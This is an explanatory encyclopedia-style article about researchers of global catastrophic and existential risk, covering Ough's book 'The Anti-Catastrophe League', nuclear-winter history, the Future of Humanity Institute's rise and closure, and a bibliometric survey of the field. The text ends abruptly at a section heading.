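# The "anti-catastrophe league": scientists who work on global catastrophic and existential risks

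## What is the "anti-catastrophe league"?

The "anti-catastrophe league" is the journalist Tom Ough's name for people around the world who study and try to prevent disasters that could kill much of humanity or end it. It comes from the title of his British non-fiction book *The Anti-Catastrophe League*, published in July 2025. The league is not a real organisation, and the people in the book work for space agencies, universities, governments, charities and private companies. In *The AI apocalypse is the least of our worries*, a review for *The Spectator*, Poole (2025) called the league a "conceit" in which everyone who studies such risks belongs to one "global society of superhero boffins", and added that it would be pleasing if they really did all work together.

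The title's history also suggests that Ough was naming a book rather than describing a group that already thought of itself as a league. He first proposed "The Doom Busters", a pun on the 1955 war film *The Dam Busters*. His agent wanted something younger readers would understand, and Ough settled on "Anti-Catastrophe" partly because he liked the sound of it.

The fourteen chapters start with asteroids and the NASA mission that changed the path of the asteroid Dimorphos in 2022 by crashing a spacecraft into it. The next chapters cover solar storms, which could bring down power grids across half the Earth; supervolcanoes, which are capable of the largest eruptions; nuclear weapons; and how to feed people if smoke or ash blocked the sunlight. Two chapters deal with climate and energy, one of which is entirely about geothermal power. Another tells the story of the Future of Humanity Institute,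 an Oxford research unit that closed in 2024. Two chapters on disease cover engineered pathogens and the history of biological weapons. Three chapters are about AI, and the last is about ageing.

The people in the league come from different professions and work on different risks. Rose Gottemoeller led the American team that negotiated the last nuclear arms treaty with Russia. John Kappenman has spent years warning about solar storms, though many in his audience are doubtful. David Denkenberger works on food supplies for a world with little sunlight. Andrew Song's business is cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight, which most governments have not requested.

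Ough calls the book journalism rather than activism and says he had no particular goal in writing it. But his publisher describes him as "embedded in this field", and after leaving *The Telegraph* in 2022 he worked for an organisation that advises philanthropists on which solutions to severe problems to fund. He chose his subjects as a reporter does, for the story and the access, so the chapters are a poor guide to how many people work on each problem. Some of the subjects don't fit the title well. Geothermal power is a source of energy and poses little threat. Ageing eventually kills most people, but it has always killed them one at a time, which is not what researchers in this area mean by a catastrophe.

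### Global catastrophic risk and existential risk

These scientists use two terms for the risks they study. A *global catastrophic risk* (GCR) is the risk of an event that kills a large share of humanity or does comparable harm worldwide. An *existential risk* is the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent loss on a similar scale, such as a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. Both definitions follow the common usage described in *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the academic literature. The survey's examples of existential catastrophe include a long-lasting global dictatorship, so a catastrophe can be existential even if nobody dies.

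"Existential risk" is the older term. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced it in a paper on human extinction, *Existential Risks* (2002), for outcomes that would either destroy the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". "Global catastrophic risk" came into common use through Bostrom and Cirkovic's essay collection *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). The editors defined it loosely, as a risk of serious damage to human well-being on a global scale. Jehn and colleagues suggest that this definition, the most widely cited, may also be the vaguest. The book does give a rough threshold, which Baum (2009) reported in a review as about 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage.

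An event can pass that threshold by a wide margin without being existential. The Black Death of the fourteenth century killed at least a third of Europe's people and perhaps a tenth of everyone alive. Europe's population recovered, though it took well over a century, and the plague did not permanently limit what later generations could do. The Second World War killed more than 60 million people, but the world's population was larger in 1950 than in 1939.

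Whether the war counts as a global catastrophe depends on the wording of the definition. It killed roughly 3 per cent of humanity, which is far more than 10 million people, but a strict reader might not call that "a large share". Covid-19 is an even closer call. Jehn and colleagues describe the pandemic as one of the closest events to a global catastrophe in recent history, which implies that it wasn't one. But it killed more than 10 million people, counting deaths above the normal rate.

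Why keep two terms at all? Much of the answer lies in arithmetic. Risk, in the usual definition that Baum gives, is probability multiplied by magnitude, so a very unlikely event can still be a large risk if enough people would die in it. Take a 1 in 100 chance of a disaster that kills half of the world's 8 billion people, and compare it with a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction:

- half of humanity dies: 0.01 × 4 billion = 40 million expected deaths
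- everyone dies: 0.001 × 8 billion = 8 million expected deaths

On these made-up figures, the first risk is five times as bad as the second. But extinction also prevents future generations from being born, whereas the survivors of the first disaster could in time rebuild and repopulate. If 100 billion people would otherwise have been born, the expected loss from extinction rises to 0.001 × 108 billion, or 108 million lives, which makes it the worse risk. Bostrom (2012) uses this reasoning in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* to argue that existential risks threaten "the entire future of humanity" and that, on many theories of value, even a small reduction in them is enormously valuable. Someone who gives little weight to people not yet born has no reason to accept the second calculation, but can still care a great deal about global catastrophes, including those that would end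 in extinction.

The term "existential" is also less precise than it looks. Imagine a world dictatorship that lasts ten thousand years and then falls. A historian looking back would say that the takeover was not an existential catastrophe, because the loss was not permanent. Someone alive at the start, who could see almost no way out, would have had good reason to treat it as one. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves examines whether to judge after the event or beforehand. A definition based on judging beforehand must also specify whether to measure the loss in humanity's potential, meaning the best future still open to it, or in expected value, meaning the average value of all its possible futures, weighted by likelihood.

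The United States Congress used a simpler definition (reproduced in Pielke's *Global Existential Risks*) in its Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, which limits existential risk to outcomes that would result in human extinction. Under that law, the ten-thousand-year dictatorship could at most be a global catastrophe, while Bostrom's original definition leaves room to call it existential.

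### Hazard, exposure, vulnerability and response

Early researchers mostly considered the dangers one at a time and asked how likely each was to end in disaster. Jehn and colleagues name *The Precipice*, a 2020 book by the philosopher Toby Ord, as one of the clearest examples of this approach. Other researchers found it too simple and borrowed a framework from the study of ordinary disasters that divides a risk into four parts: the *hazard* (the harmful event), the *exposure* (who and what is in its way), the *vulnerability* (how easily they are hurt), and the *response* (how well they react).

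In a large volcanic eruption, for example, the hazard is the eruption and the cooling that follows. The eruption throws sulphur gas into the stratosphere, the layer of air above the weather. There the gas turns into tiny droplets that reflect sunlight, which cools the ground below for one to several years. Growing seasons shorten, frosts come at the wrong time, and harvests fall in many countries at once.

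Exposure depends on where the cooling occurs. It includes the grain-growing regions that lose part of their season and the people who eat that grain, who may live an ocean away and notice no change in the weather. Vulnerability varies among people who are equally exposed. A rich country with months of stored grain can buy enough food to get through a bad year. In a poor country that imports most of its food, many households already spend half their income on food, so if prices double, they go hungry.

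The response can then ease or worsen the shortage. Governments might share out their stocks, send grain meant for livestock to people instead, help farmers switch to hardier crops, and turn to resilient foods, which could be produced at scale if sunlight, trade or industry failed. Or the big exporters might panic and keep their grain at home. Prices would then jump even in countries with good harvests, and a shortage that the world could have absorbed would become a famine in the places least able to pay.

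So the same eruption might lead to a year of expensive bread or to millions of deaths, depending on factors other than the volcano's size. Nobody knows how to stop a large eruption, although Ough devotes a chapter to people who want to try. For now, most of what people can do is address the other parts of the risk.

This complicates the idea of a league. A volcanologist understands the hazard, but agronomists, grain traders, development economists and the officials who manage food reserves know the most about vulnerability and response. If the league includes anyone whose work lowers the risk of global catastrophe, then it includes a civil servant in charge of a national grain store, who probably doesn't think of themselves as a member.

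### Generalists and hazard specialists

Ough's book includes two kinds of researcher, and the difference matters for almost any claim about the field. *Generalists* study global catastrophic risk as such, across several hazards. *Hazard specialists*, such as volcanologists, epidemiologists and arms controllers, trained in one hazard and may never use the term "global catastrophic risk".

The generalists are easy to find because they say what they are doing. Many of the most productive authors in the survey by Jehn and colleagues work or worked at a handful of small institutes, including the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, and Denkenberger's organisation, the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED). Some of them call their field "Existential Risk Studies". *Democratising Risk*, a critical essay about it, lists the field's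 aims as identifying existential and catastrophic risks, mapping their possible causes, working out the ethical implications of such catastrophes, and devising ways to prevent them.

A hazard specialist usually has a narrower job than a generalist and works in an older field. Most volcanologists spend far more time on the danger to towns near a volcano than on the danger to world harvests. Gottemoeller worked in arms control, which had its own experts, treaties and disputes decades before anyone used the term "global catastrophic risk". Such specialists may do more to prevent a catastrophe than any generalist does, without thinking of it as one of many global catastrophic risks.

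Some groups and researchers are hard to class as either specialists or generalists. ALLFED works only on food shortages, but nuclear war, volcanic eruptions and asteroid impacts would all cause them. Many researchers who study the dangers of AI are specialists by training but came to the subject through generalist writing. In the survey, papers on AI share an unusually large part of their references with the founding texts of the generalist field. Jehn and colleagues attribute this to the early generalists' interest in advanced AI.

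Any count of "the community" therefore depends on the definition used. Jehn and colleagues searched a database of academic works for the phrases "global catastrophic risk" and "existential risk" and found 3,437 documents. They then discarded the many that were unrelated to the subject, such as papers that use "existential risk" to mean an illness that threatens a patient's life. It is harder to correct for the relevant papers that the search missed, such as those on eruptions or smallpox that use neither phrase. Jehn and colleagues acknowledge that the literature relevant to these risks is "much larger" than the part they cover.

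Researchers have studied nuclear war for about as long as human-made climate change, and few dangers fit the definition of a GCR better. Yet when Jehn and colleagues grouped their documents by shared references, climate change formed a large cluster and nuclear war formed none. Specialists in nuclear war probably write for one another in their own vocabulary and have had little need of the generalists' terms, so this kind of analysis can miss their work. The field is small, with a few well-known names, if only generalists are counted, but it grows to many thousands of people if it includes every specialist whose work bears on one of the hazards. Most of them have never described their work as research on GCRs.

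### One community, several, or a label

If the league is a real group, it might be what political scientists call an *epistemic community*, a network of experts who share beliefs about causes and standards of evidence, and whom policymakers consult. The American political scientist Peter Haas gave the idea its best-known form in 1992, and one of his cases was the ozone layer. Atmospheric scientists working in different countries and for different employers agreed that certain industrial gases were destroying ozone and agreed on which measurements would show it. Governments turned to them when negotiating limits on the gases. These scientists counted as a community without a common organisation, so the league could still be one even though it has no organisation either.

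The definition requires more than a shared worry. Two people can both fear the end of civilisation but disagree about what would cause it, or what counts as a reason to expect it. Astronomers can count the large asteroids that cross the Earth's orbit and calculate their paths. No AI takeover has ever happened, so estimates of that risk rest on argument, experiments with existing systems and expert judgement. Poole, who takes the asteroid chapter seriously and dismisses most of the AI material, compares putting probabilities on one-off catastrophes to "blindfold darts". A specialist with the same attitude could hardly share standards of evidence with a generalist who puts both dangers in one table of percentages.

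Shared vocabulary is limited evidence of a community. Jehn and colleagues found that most branches of the literature cite the founding generalist texts, but they suspect that authors often cite them just to borrow a definition. Stronger evidence would be specialists in different hazards who use one another's methods, change their minds because of one another's findings, and give governments consistent advice. If specialists do this mainly with others who study the same hazard, Ough's league is several epistemic communities, some of them much older than the generalist one. If even the generalists agree on little beyond the importance of the subject, "anti-catastrophe league" is only a label.

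## How did scientists begin to organise against global catastrophes?

Scientists first organised against a possible global catastrophe in 1945, and many of them had helped to build the nuclear weapons they feared. Writers had imagined the end of humanity long before, as in Mary Shelley's novel *The Last Man* (1826), in which a plague kills almost everyone on Earth. But Beard and Torres (2024) point out in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, a history of the field, that until the second half of the twentieth century scientists agreed on only one thing that could end humanity, the slow running-down of the universe. Nuclear weapons were a more urgent threat.

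### The atomic scientists

In December 1945, four months after the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, veterans of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb, founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. The magazine gave physicists a place to explain to politicians and voters what the bomb could do, and to argue about who should control it.

In 1947 the Bulletin introduced the Doomsday Clock, on which midnight represents global destruction, and set it at seven minutes to midnight. The clock stood at two minutes in 1953, after the United States and the Soviet Union had tested hydrogen bombs, and at 17 minutes in 1991, as the Cold War ended. Its settings are judgements rather than measurements, so it is more useful as publicity than as data. The magazine now covers climate change, biosecurity and AI as well as nuclear weapons. Its website has more than 500,000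 readers a month, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *2025 Annual Report*.

The hydrogen bomb raised the possibility that radioactive fallout from a war could kill people far from any target. In 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein issued a manifesto with nine other prominent scientists and thinkers. One was the geneticist Hermann Muller, who had won a Nobel Prize for discovering that radiation causes mutations. The signatories warned that a war with hydrogen bombs "might possibly put an end to the human race", and that most victims would die slowly of disease. They admitted that nobody knew how far the fallout would spread.

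The manifesto also called on scientists to meet and assess the danger. Russell and the physicist Joseph Rotblat, another veteran of the Manhattan Project, arranged the first meeting in 1957 in the Canadian fishing village of Pugwash, which gave its name to a long series of conferences. Scientists from both sides of the Cold War attended as individuals rather than as government representatives. This let them discuss ideas for arms control in private, when an official who did the same might have seemed to be making an offer. Some of them advised their governments afterwards. The conferences shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with Rotblat. It is hard to establish how much the conferences achieved, because the talks were private and any arms treaty has many causes.

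Some of these scientists wanted more than treaties. Einstein thought humanity would be safe only if a "supra-national organization" alone had the authority to possess nuclear weapons, but no government that had them agreed to this.

Scientists in other fields also began warning the public. The marine biologist Rachel Carson wrote *Silent Spring* (1962) about the damage pesticides do, and in 1969 students and staff at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology founded the Union of Concerned Scientists to oppose the misuse of science. In 1972 the Club of Rome, a group of scientists, economists and officials, published *The Limits to Growth*, which used a computer model to track population, industry, pollution, food and natural resources together. Some of the warnings proved wrong. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologists Paul and Anne Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people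 would soon starve. Famines on that scale did not come, partly because farmers learned to grow much more food.

### The nuclear winter warnings

In the early 1980s scientists discovered that smoke from a nuclear war might darken the planet, a danger the Russell–Einstein Manifesto of 1955 had not mentioned. The idea came partly from research on dinosaurs. Many scientists at the time doubted that mass extinctions had happened, and thought they only appeared to have happened because of gaps in the fossil record. In 1980 the physicist Luis Alvarez, his son Walter, a geologist, and two colleagues proposed that an asteroid had killed the dinosaurs by throwing up enough dust to block the sunlight. If dust from an impact could do this, smoke from a war might too.

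In the proposed scenario, nuclear explosions would set cities on fire, and the largest fires would carry soot into the stratosphere, where rain could not wash it out. The soot would absorb sunlight, leaving the ground below dark and cold. Crops would then fail in many countries, including some that had taken no part in the war.

In December 1983, the atmospheric scientist Richard Turco, the astronomer Carl Sagan and three colleagues published a modelling study in *Science*, which found that a major nuclear war could keep inland temperatures below freezing for months. Turco called this "nuclear winter". Biologists were needed to work out what such cold would do to plants, animals and harvests. Sagan and the biologist Paul Ehrlich organised a two-day conference on the question, which led to the book *The Cold and the Dark* (1984). For a few years at least, these specialists used one another's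 findings, as members of an epistemic community would.

Sagan, who was also a television star thanks to the series *Cosmos*, wrote a cover story on nuclear winter for *Parade* magazine. It was published on 30 October 1983, about two months before the paper appeared. In it, Sagan told millions of readers that human extinction was "a real possibility". Sagan discussed the policy implications in *Foreign Affairs*, arguing that a large attack that wrecked the global climate might ruin the attacker even if nobody fired back.

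Other scientists disliked the publicity, and some doubted the numbers. The original model treated the atmosphere as a single column of air and left out the oceans, which hold a lot of heat. In 1986 the climate scientists Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider used a three-dimensional model and found much milder cooling, though still enough to threaten harvests. Researchers still argue about how much soot would reach the stratosphere.

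Beard and Torres think the warnings had a significant effect. They cite the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, who told Ronald Reagan in 1988 that Sagan had been "a major influence" on ending nuclear proliferation. One politician's remark to another is weak evidence, though, and both leaders had other reasons to want fewer weapons.

In the four-part framework, the scientists of this period concentrated on the hazard. They wanted to prevent nuclear war, and many opposed civil defence and other measures to reduce people's vulnerability. They doubted that such measures would work and feared that governments would take more risks if they thought their citizens could survive. This was a reasonable position for campaigners, but as a result few people asked how anyone would eat during a nuclear winter. Denkenberger worked on that problem about thirty years later.

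### Transhumanism and the idea of existential risk

By 2000 scientists had warned about many possible catastrophes, including some from technologies that barely existed. A few writers began to consider these dangers together, among them the philosopher John Leslie in *The End of the World* (1996) and the astronomer Martin Rees in *Our Final Century* (2003). Rees put civilisation's chance of surviving the next hundred years at about 50 per cent. Beard and Torres see little scientific value in that estimate but credit him with drawing attention to the subject.

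They date the field itself to Bostrom's 2002 paper. Apart from defining existential risk, the paper sorted such catastrophes by how they would end rather than by what would cause them:

- **Bangs:** a sudden disaster, accidental or deliberate, wipes out intelligent life from Earth.
- **Crunches:** human life continues, but humanity permanently loses the chance to become "posthuman".
- **Shrieks:** some form of posthumanity arises, but it is a very narrow part of what would have been possible and desirable.
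- **Whimpers:** a posthuman civilisation arises and then gradually loses almost everything we value.

A nuclear physicist of the 1950s would have recognised the bangs but not the other three categories, which assume that humanity ought to turn into something else. That is the central hope of *transhumanism*, the view that people should use technology to overcome their biological limits and live much longer, healthier and more intelligent lives. Bostrom had joined the Extropians, an online group of transhumanists, in the 1990s and co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. Other Extropians included Anders Sandberg, a neuroscientist who later became one of Bostrom's first employees, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI who was at first excited about the technology and later came to fear it.

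Transhumanists had an unusual amount to lose from extinction, because they expected so much of the future. In a 2003 paper, *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom estimated how many people could live in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. If the supercluster contains 10<sup>13</sup> stars, and the region around each could support 10<sup>10</sup> people, 10<sup>23</sup> people could live there in each century. If computers could simulate human minds, the figure would rise to about 10<sup>38</sup>. For anyone who thinks creating more happy lives is good in itself, losing such a future would be far worse than any past disaster.

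The technologies that might extend life or improve the mind, such as genetic engineering, nanotechnology and advanced AI, might also kill everyone. The computer scientist Bill Joy argued in *Wired* in 2000 that people should give up the most dangerous research. Transhumanists could not easily accept that, so they needed to find out how to develop these technologies safely.

Beard and Torres argue that these values led early researchers to concentrate on a few risks from technology. They also argue that the values narrowed the field, since most people neither wish to become posthuman nor feel a duty to create as many happy people as possible. However, the concept of existential risk does not depend on these values, because anyone who wants their grandchildren to have grandchildren has enough reason to worry about extinction.

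### How the Future of Humanity Institute worked

Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005 with three years of funding from James Martin, a computing entrepreneur and futurist who had just given the university more than £70 million. FHI received £1.3 million of that between 2006 and 2012, according to the institute's final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024). In the early years, Bostrom had only three other salaried researchers.

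At first they spent much of their time on the ethics of human enhancement, which the European Union was willing to fund. But in 2008 FHI held a conference on global catastrophic risk, and Bostrom and the astrophysicist Milan Ćirković published the collection *Global Catastrophic Risks*. Its chapters, by writers from many disciplines, cover risks from nature, from unintended consequences and from hostile acts. Unlike Pugwash, which had brought together people who disagreed about one danger, this new kind of gathering brought together people who worked on different dangers and might never have read about each other's.

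Bostrom tried to protect the staff from the usual demands of a university. They did not have to teach, and as funding improved they felt less pressure to publish in academic journals. They held few planning meetings and spent a lot of time arguing at whiteboards. But FHI gave people contracts of only two or three years, and Sandberg estimates that it offered an extension to about 30 per cent of them. This let Bostrom take a chance on unusual candidates without having to keep those who didn't work out.

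Some of the research tried to estimate the odds of something that has never happened. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall used the age of our species to estimate an upper limit on the risk of extinction from natural causes. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years, or 3,000 centuries. If natural causes had a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in each century, the chance of our surviving this long would be 0.99<sup>3000</sup>, which is less than one in a trillion. The natural risk is therefore probably much lower than 1 per cent per century, and any large risk this century must come mainly from people.

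However, a long record of survival might make the past look safer than it was, because nobody can observe a history in which their own species died out. FHI researchers also studied this distortion, which Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom called the "anthropic shadow". Snyder-Beattie and colleagues took such effects into account in their estimate.

Ord, Sandberg and Rafaela Hillerbrand examined a different problem, which is that a risk calculation may itself be wrong. Their example was the fear that a particle accelerator might destroy the planet. Suppose physicists calculate the odds of disaster as one in a billion. If one such calculation in a thousand contains a serious mistake, the chance of a mistake matters much more than the calculated figure.

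FHI's usual method was to find a neglected topic, show that research on it was possible, attract people to it and then let others take over. Its biggest success of this kind was AI. Bostrom began a book on existential risk in 2009, but the chapter on AI grew into a book of its own, *Superintelligence* (2014). FHI hired technical researchers on AI safety in 2011 and 2012, and in 2017 the political scientist Allan Dafoe set up a group to study how governments and companies should manage AI. The group became FHI's largest team.

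*Superintelligence* was a bestseller, and donations rose sharply afterwards. Just before the Covid-19 pandemic, FHI had around 40 staff, as well as interns and visitors, in an office so crowded that people stood through research meetings.

### Three more institutes

For several years FHI had few counterparts. In 2011 the risk researchers Seth Baum and Tony Barrett founded the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a small American think tank outside any university. Its main project was an "integrated assessment" of all the global catastrophic risks. Baum described its aim as finding the total risk and its most worrying parts, in a talk announced in the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Integrated Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk and AI with Seth Baum*. Such an assessment can reveal trade-offs that a specialist might miss. For instance, keeping nuclear explosives ready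 to deflect an asteroid would lower the risk of an impact but might raise the risk of war.

Cambridge got its own institute, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), in 2012. The encyclopedia article *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk* lists its founders as Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an administrator at FHI, became its first executive director. Sandberg remembers him as the only person known to be able to work on the bus between Oxford and Cambridge. CSER put more effort into policy and into methods for questioning experts. The University of Cambridge's *Existential risk* describes one of CSER's specialities, structured expert elicitation, as a way to consult experts when data are lacking while controlling for their biases.

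The Future of Life Institute, founded in 2014 and led by the physicist Max Tegmark, was less like a university department. It gave out grants and held conferences, including meetings on AI in Puerto Rico in 2015 and at Asilomar in California in 2017. FHI researchers took part in both and received $1.8 million from its first round of grants. The institute now works mainly on AI. In its *2024 Annual Report* (2026), Tegmark and the executive director, Anthony Aguirre, say the race to build human-level AI has made its mission more urgent than ever.

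These institutes shared staff and funders and read much of the same work, which is one reason the generalists look more like a community than the hazard specialists do. Their small size was also a weakness, because it made them depend heavily on a few people and, at Oxford and Cambridge, on the goodwill of the university.

### Why Oxford closed it

FHI closed on 16 April 2024. Its members and Oxford have given different explanations, and the members have said much more.

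In its closing notice, the Future of Humanity Institute blamed its closure on "increasing administrative headwinds" in the Faculty of Philosophy, which housed it. The faculty stopped it from raising money or hiring staff in 2020, and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. Sandberg calls this a "gradual suffocation" and says an administrator once needed 308 emails to get a small grant paid into the institute's account, after both the funder and the university had approved it. Cherwell, an Oxford student newspaper, reported that Bostrom complained of a "pressure to conform".

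The delays had practical consequences. Jan Kulveit, who had led a forecasting project at FHI during the first wave of Covid-19, wanted to expand it to warn countries about later waves. A philanthropist offered to pay, but the expansion never happened. Kulveit told Ough that the university would have found it too difficult to accept the grant, partly because the project needed outside software engineers.

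Some former staff partly blamed FHI. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative", and Sandberg admits that it put too little effort into university politics. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran its programme for young researchers, resigned in August 2021 with a letter praising Bostrom's intellectual leadership but criticising his management. Cotton-Barratt thought Bostrom delegated badly and put research ahead of relations with the university. The letter reached the faculty, though Cotton-Barratt had not sent it there. FHI also asked its largest donor to press the vice-chancellor for more independence, which Oxford did not welcome.

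Two scandals followed. In late 2022 the cryptocurrency business of Sam Bankman-Fried, a major donor to effective altruism, collapsed in a fraud that embarrassed many of FHI's allies. In January 2023 Bostrom published an apology for a 1996 email to the Extropians. Bostrom had claimed in the email that Black people were less intelligent than white people, and had used a racial slur. Bostrom released the email after learning that Torres, who had co-written the history with Beard and was by then a prominent critic of the field, was likely to do so. Some of FHI's own staff disapproved of the apology. Oxford suspended Bostrom while it investigated, and concluded in August 2023 that Bostrom was not a racist and that the apology was sincere.

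Oxford has said little about the closure. It told Ough that it regularly considers how best to structure research, and that this had led it to close the institute. It also acknowledged FHI's "important contribution" to the field. According to Bostrom, the university said privately that it lacked the capacity to manage FHI and that the email had nothing to do with the decision. Oxford has not contradicted this, but the chair of the philosophy faculty declined to comment, so the faculty's side of the quarrel is largely missing.

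The hiring freeze began about two years before the first of the two scandals, so neither scandal can have started the dispute, though both may have left FHI with fewer defenders. A clash over how to run an institute fits the evidence better. Philosophers in the faculty valued papers in respected journals and appointments that might last for decades, while FHI valued useful ideas from any discipline and wanted to hire quickly. FHI considered moving to the physics faculty or leaving Oxford, but its staff liked being part of the university, and it did neither in time.

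### What happened to the people and the other institutes

Dafoe's group had already left, becoming independent in 2021 as the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) to get away from the faculty's restrictions. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes 2025 as its most productive year of research yet. Dozens of other former FHI staff work for AI companies, think tanks and government agencies.

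Ord and Fin Moorhouse, another former FHI researcher, joined Forethought, a non-profit in Oxford, unconnected to the university, that studies the transition to extremely capable AI. Sandberg went to the Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research in Stockholm, which covers about as wide a range of subjects as FHI did. Stuart Armstrong, one of the early AI safety researchers, co-founded a company that is trying to build safer AI. Bostrom told Ough in 2024, "I feel I've had my fill of academia."

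The closure therefore dispersed FHI's staff, but few of them left the field. Most of their new employers focus on AI, and few would pay someone to move between risks as different as asteroids and totalitarianism.

Ough noted that a sister institute, the Global Priorities Institute, had survived in Oxford's philosophy faculty. Founded in 2018, it studied how to do the most good and published in conventional academic journals. It closed at the end of July 2025, fifteen months after FHI and in the same month that Ough's book came out.

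CSER is now one of three research centres in Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity, and its director in 2026 is Professor S. M. Amadae. Since FHI closed, CSER has been the oldest of the generalist institutes still working inside a university.

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) has survived on a much smaller scale. In its *2024 Annual Report*, Baum wrote that GCRI was ending the year with its "smallest team ever". Barrett had just moved to a job in the US Department of Homeland Security and stayed on only as an adviser. But GCRI still publishes, and in 2026 it produced a collection of articles on world peace and a report by Baum and four colleagues on how armed forces affect global catastrophic risk.

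Baum has also come to doubt how experts in the field try to influence governments. On a personal website, Baum (2026) argues that by giving neutral advice directly to officials, these experts have cut ordinary citizens out of the process and left nobody to push back when officials make bad decisions. Baum would rather help citizens to organise, and points to the Americans who campaigned for nuclear arms control in the 1980s.

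## How many researchers are there, and who are they?

Probably no more than a few hundred people work for institutes that study global catastrophic risk in general. More than a thousand work on AI safety, and many thousands work on pandemics, nuclear war and other hazards. These figures are rough because the field has no degree, licence or membership list that shows who belongs to it. The most careful evidence comes from the survey by Jehn and colleagues, which covers papers rather than people.

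### How to count a field by its papers

Jehn and colleagues searched OpenAlex, a free catalogue of academic works, for "global catastrophic risk" and "existential risk" on 3 July 2024. The search covered titles, abstracts and, where available, full text. They sorted the 3,437 results using *bibliographic coupling*, which treats two documents as similar if they cite the same earlier works. A paper on volcanoes and a paper on nuclear war may share few words, but if both cite the same studies of failed harvests, they are probably about related problems.

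Some shared references are more informative than others. Almost anyone who writes about existential risk might cite Bostrom's 2002 paper for a definition. Two papers that cite the same obscure study of edible leaves probably have much more in common. Jehn and colleagues therefore divided the weight of each shared reference by the number of times the whole dataset cites it. Suppose two papers share two references, one with ten citations in the dataset and one with only two:

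- reference with ten citations: 1/10 = 0.1
- reference with two citations: 1/2 = 0.5
- strength of the link between the papers: 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6

The rarer reference adds five times as much to the link as the common one. Without this adjustment, a few famous works would make most of the literature look alike.

A standard program, VOSviewer, then grouped the documents into clusters, with stronger links within clusters than between them. Jehn and colleagues removed documents that had little or no overlap with the rest, and clusters of five documents or fewer. The nine of them then read the titles and abstracts and decided what each cluster was about. They dropped eight clusters that a majority thought irrelevant, and later three small ones that contained hardly any relevant work. This left 1,105 documents in ten clusters, just under a third of the original results.

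The last steps depend on judgement. An anonymous referee of the draft by Jehn and colleagues thought the methods solid but warned that another team would be unlikely to get exactly the same results. Five of the nine people making the judgements listed affiliations with ALLFED or CSER, two of the institutes whose output they were counting. Insiders are good at recognising a relevant paper, but they may also find familiar work more central than an outsider would.

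The filtering also removed some relevant work. Roughly half of the original documents had no connection to the main group, in some cases only because OpenAlex had a faulty list of their references. One of these was *Democratising Risk*, the critical essay on the field, co-written by Luke Kemp, one of the survey's authors. Jehn and colleagues checked the unconnected documents by hand and discussed the important ones, but left them out of the statistics.

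### What the papers are about

The number of new documents published each year grew from about 10 in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023. It rose by an average of about 23 per cent a year, doubling every three to four years. But even in 2023 there were only about three new documents a week, including some that mention the subject just in passing.

*Accumulating evidence using crowdsourcing and machine learning* (Shackelford, Kemp and colleagues, 2020) provides a partial check on the trend. It describes a bibliography of the field built with the help of researchers who tag relevant articles by hand. The bibliography shows similar growth, so the rise is not just a result of more people using "existential risk" to mean something else. The two projects share some authors, including Kemp, so they may also share some opinions about what counts as relevant.

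The number of new documents fell in 2020, although science as a whole had no such dip. Only the cluster on pandemics grew. Jehn and colleagues suspect that people who usually studied other risks had turned to Covid-19, either in their research or by leaving academic work for a while. If so, many generalists can switch to studying a different hazard within months, which would be hard for a specialist such as a volcanologist.

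The ten clusters cover a wide range of subjects:

| Cluster | Typical subjects |
|---|---|
| Foundations | Definitions, ways of classifying risks, duties to future generations |
| Artificial intelligence | How AI might cause a catastrophe, and arguments that the danger is overstated |
| Climate change | Routes from warming to global catastrophe, and the risks of cooling the planet artificially |
| Governance | International rules, and why governments neglect unprecedented risks |
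| Pandemics | Covid-19, earlier epidemics, diseases that spread from animals |
| Transhumanism | Whether changing human biology would make catastrophe more or less likely |
| Global resilience and food security | Resilient foods, and islands that might survive a catastrophe |
| Risk management and mitigation | Failures that spread from one system to another |
| Reasoning and risk | Biases in how people think about disasters, and the influence of science fiction |
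| Emerging biotechnologies | New ways to alter living things, and their possible misuse |

AI is the largest subject, with about a quarter of the publications in a typical year, and climate change is a close second. Almost all the other clusters also discuss AI to some extent. The United Nations has had different priorities. In a study cited by Jehn and colleagues, Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson found that 69 per cent of the references to existential hazards in the UN's digital library were about nuclear war.

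Jehn and colleagues trace the emphasis on AI to the field's early years, but another referee disputed this. The referee pointed out that Bostrom's 2002 paper has only one paragraph on AI and that the 2008 collection *Global Catastrophic Risks* has only one chapter on it, and argued that researchers turned to AI later, after studying it more. The referee is right about the founding texts, and Jehn and colleagues acknowledge in the published survey that the 2002 paper mentions AI only in passing. But the clusters' shares of the literature have stayed fairly similar since about 2010, so interest in AI seems to have begun well before chatbots made the subject popular.

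A researcher can belong to a cluster without being a generalist. In many fields, authors bring up global catastrophe for discussion and then return to their main topic. The food cluster, by contrast, began in 2015 with two papers, one by Denkenberger and Joshua Pearce that compared the costs of resilient foods, and one by Baum, Denkenberger and others on ways to make the food supply more robust. Most of the later papers in the cluster build on those two. This is the survey's clearest case of generalists' ideas leading to a practical line of research.

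### Who writes them

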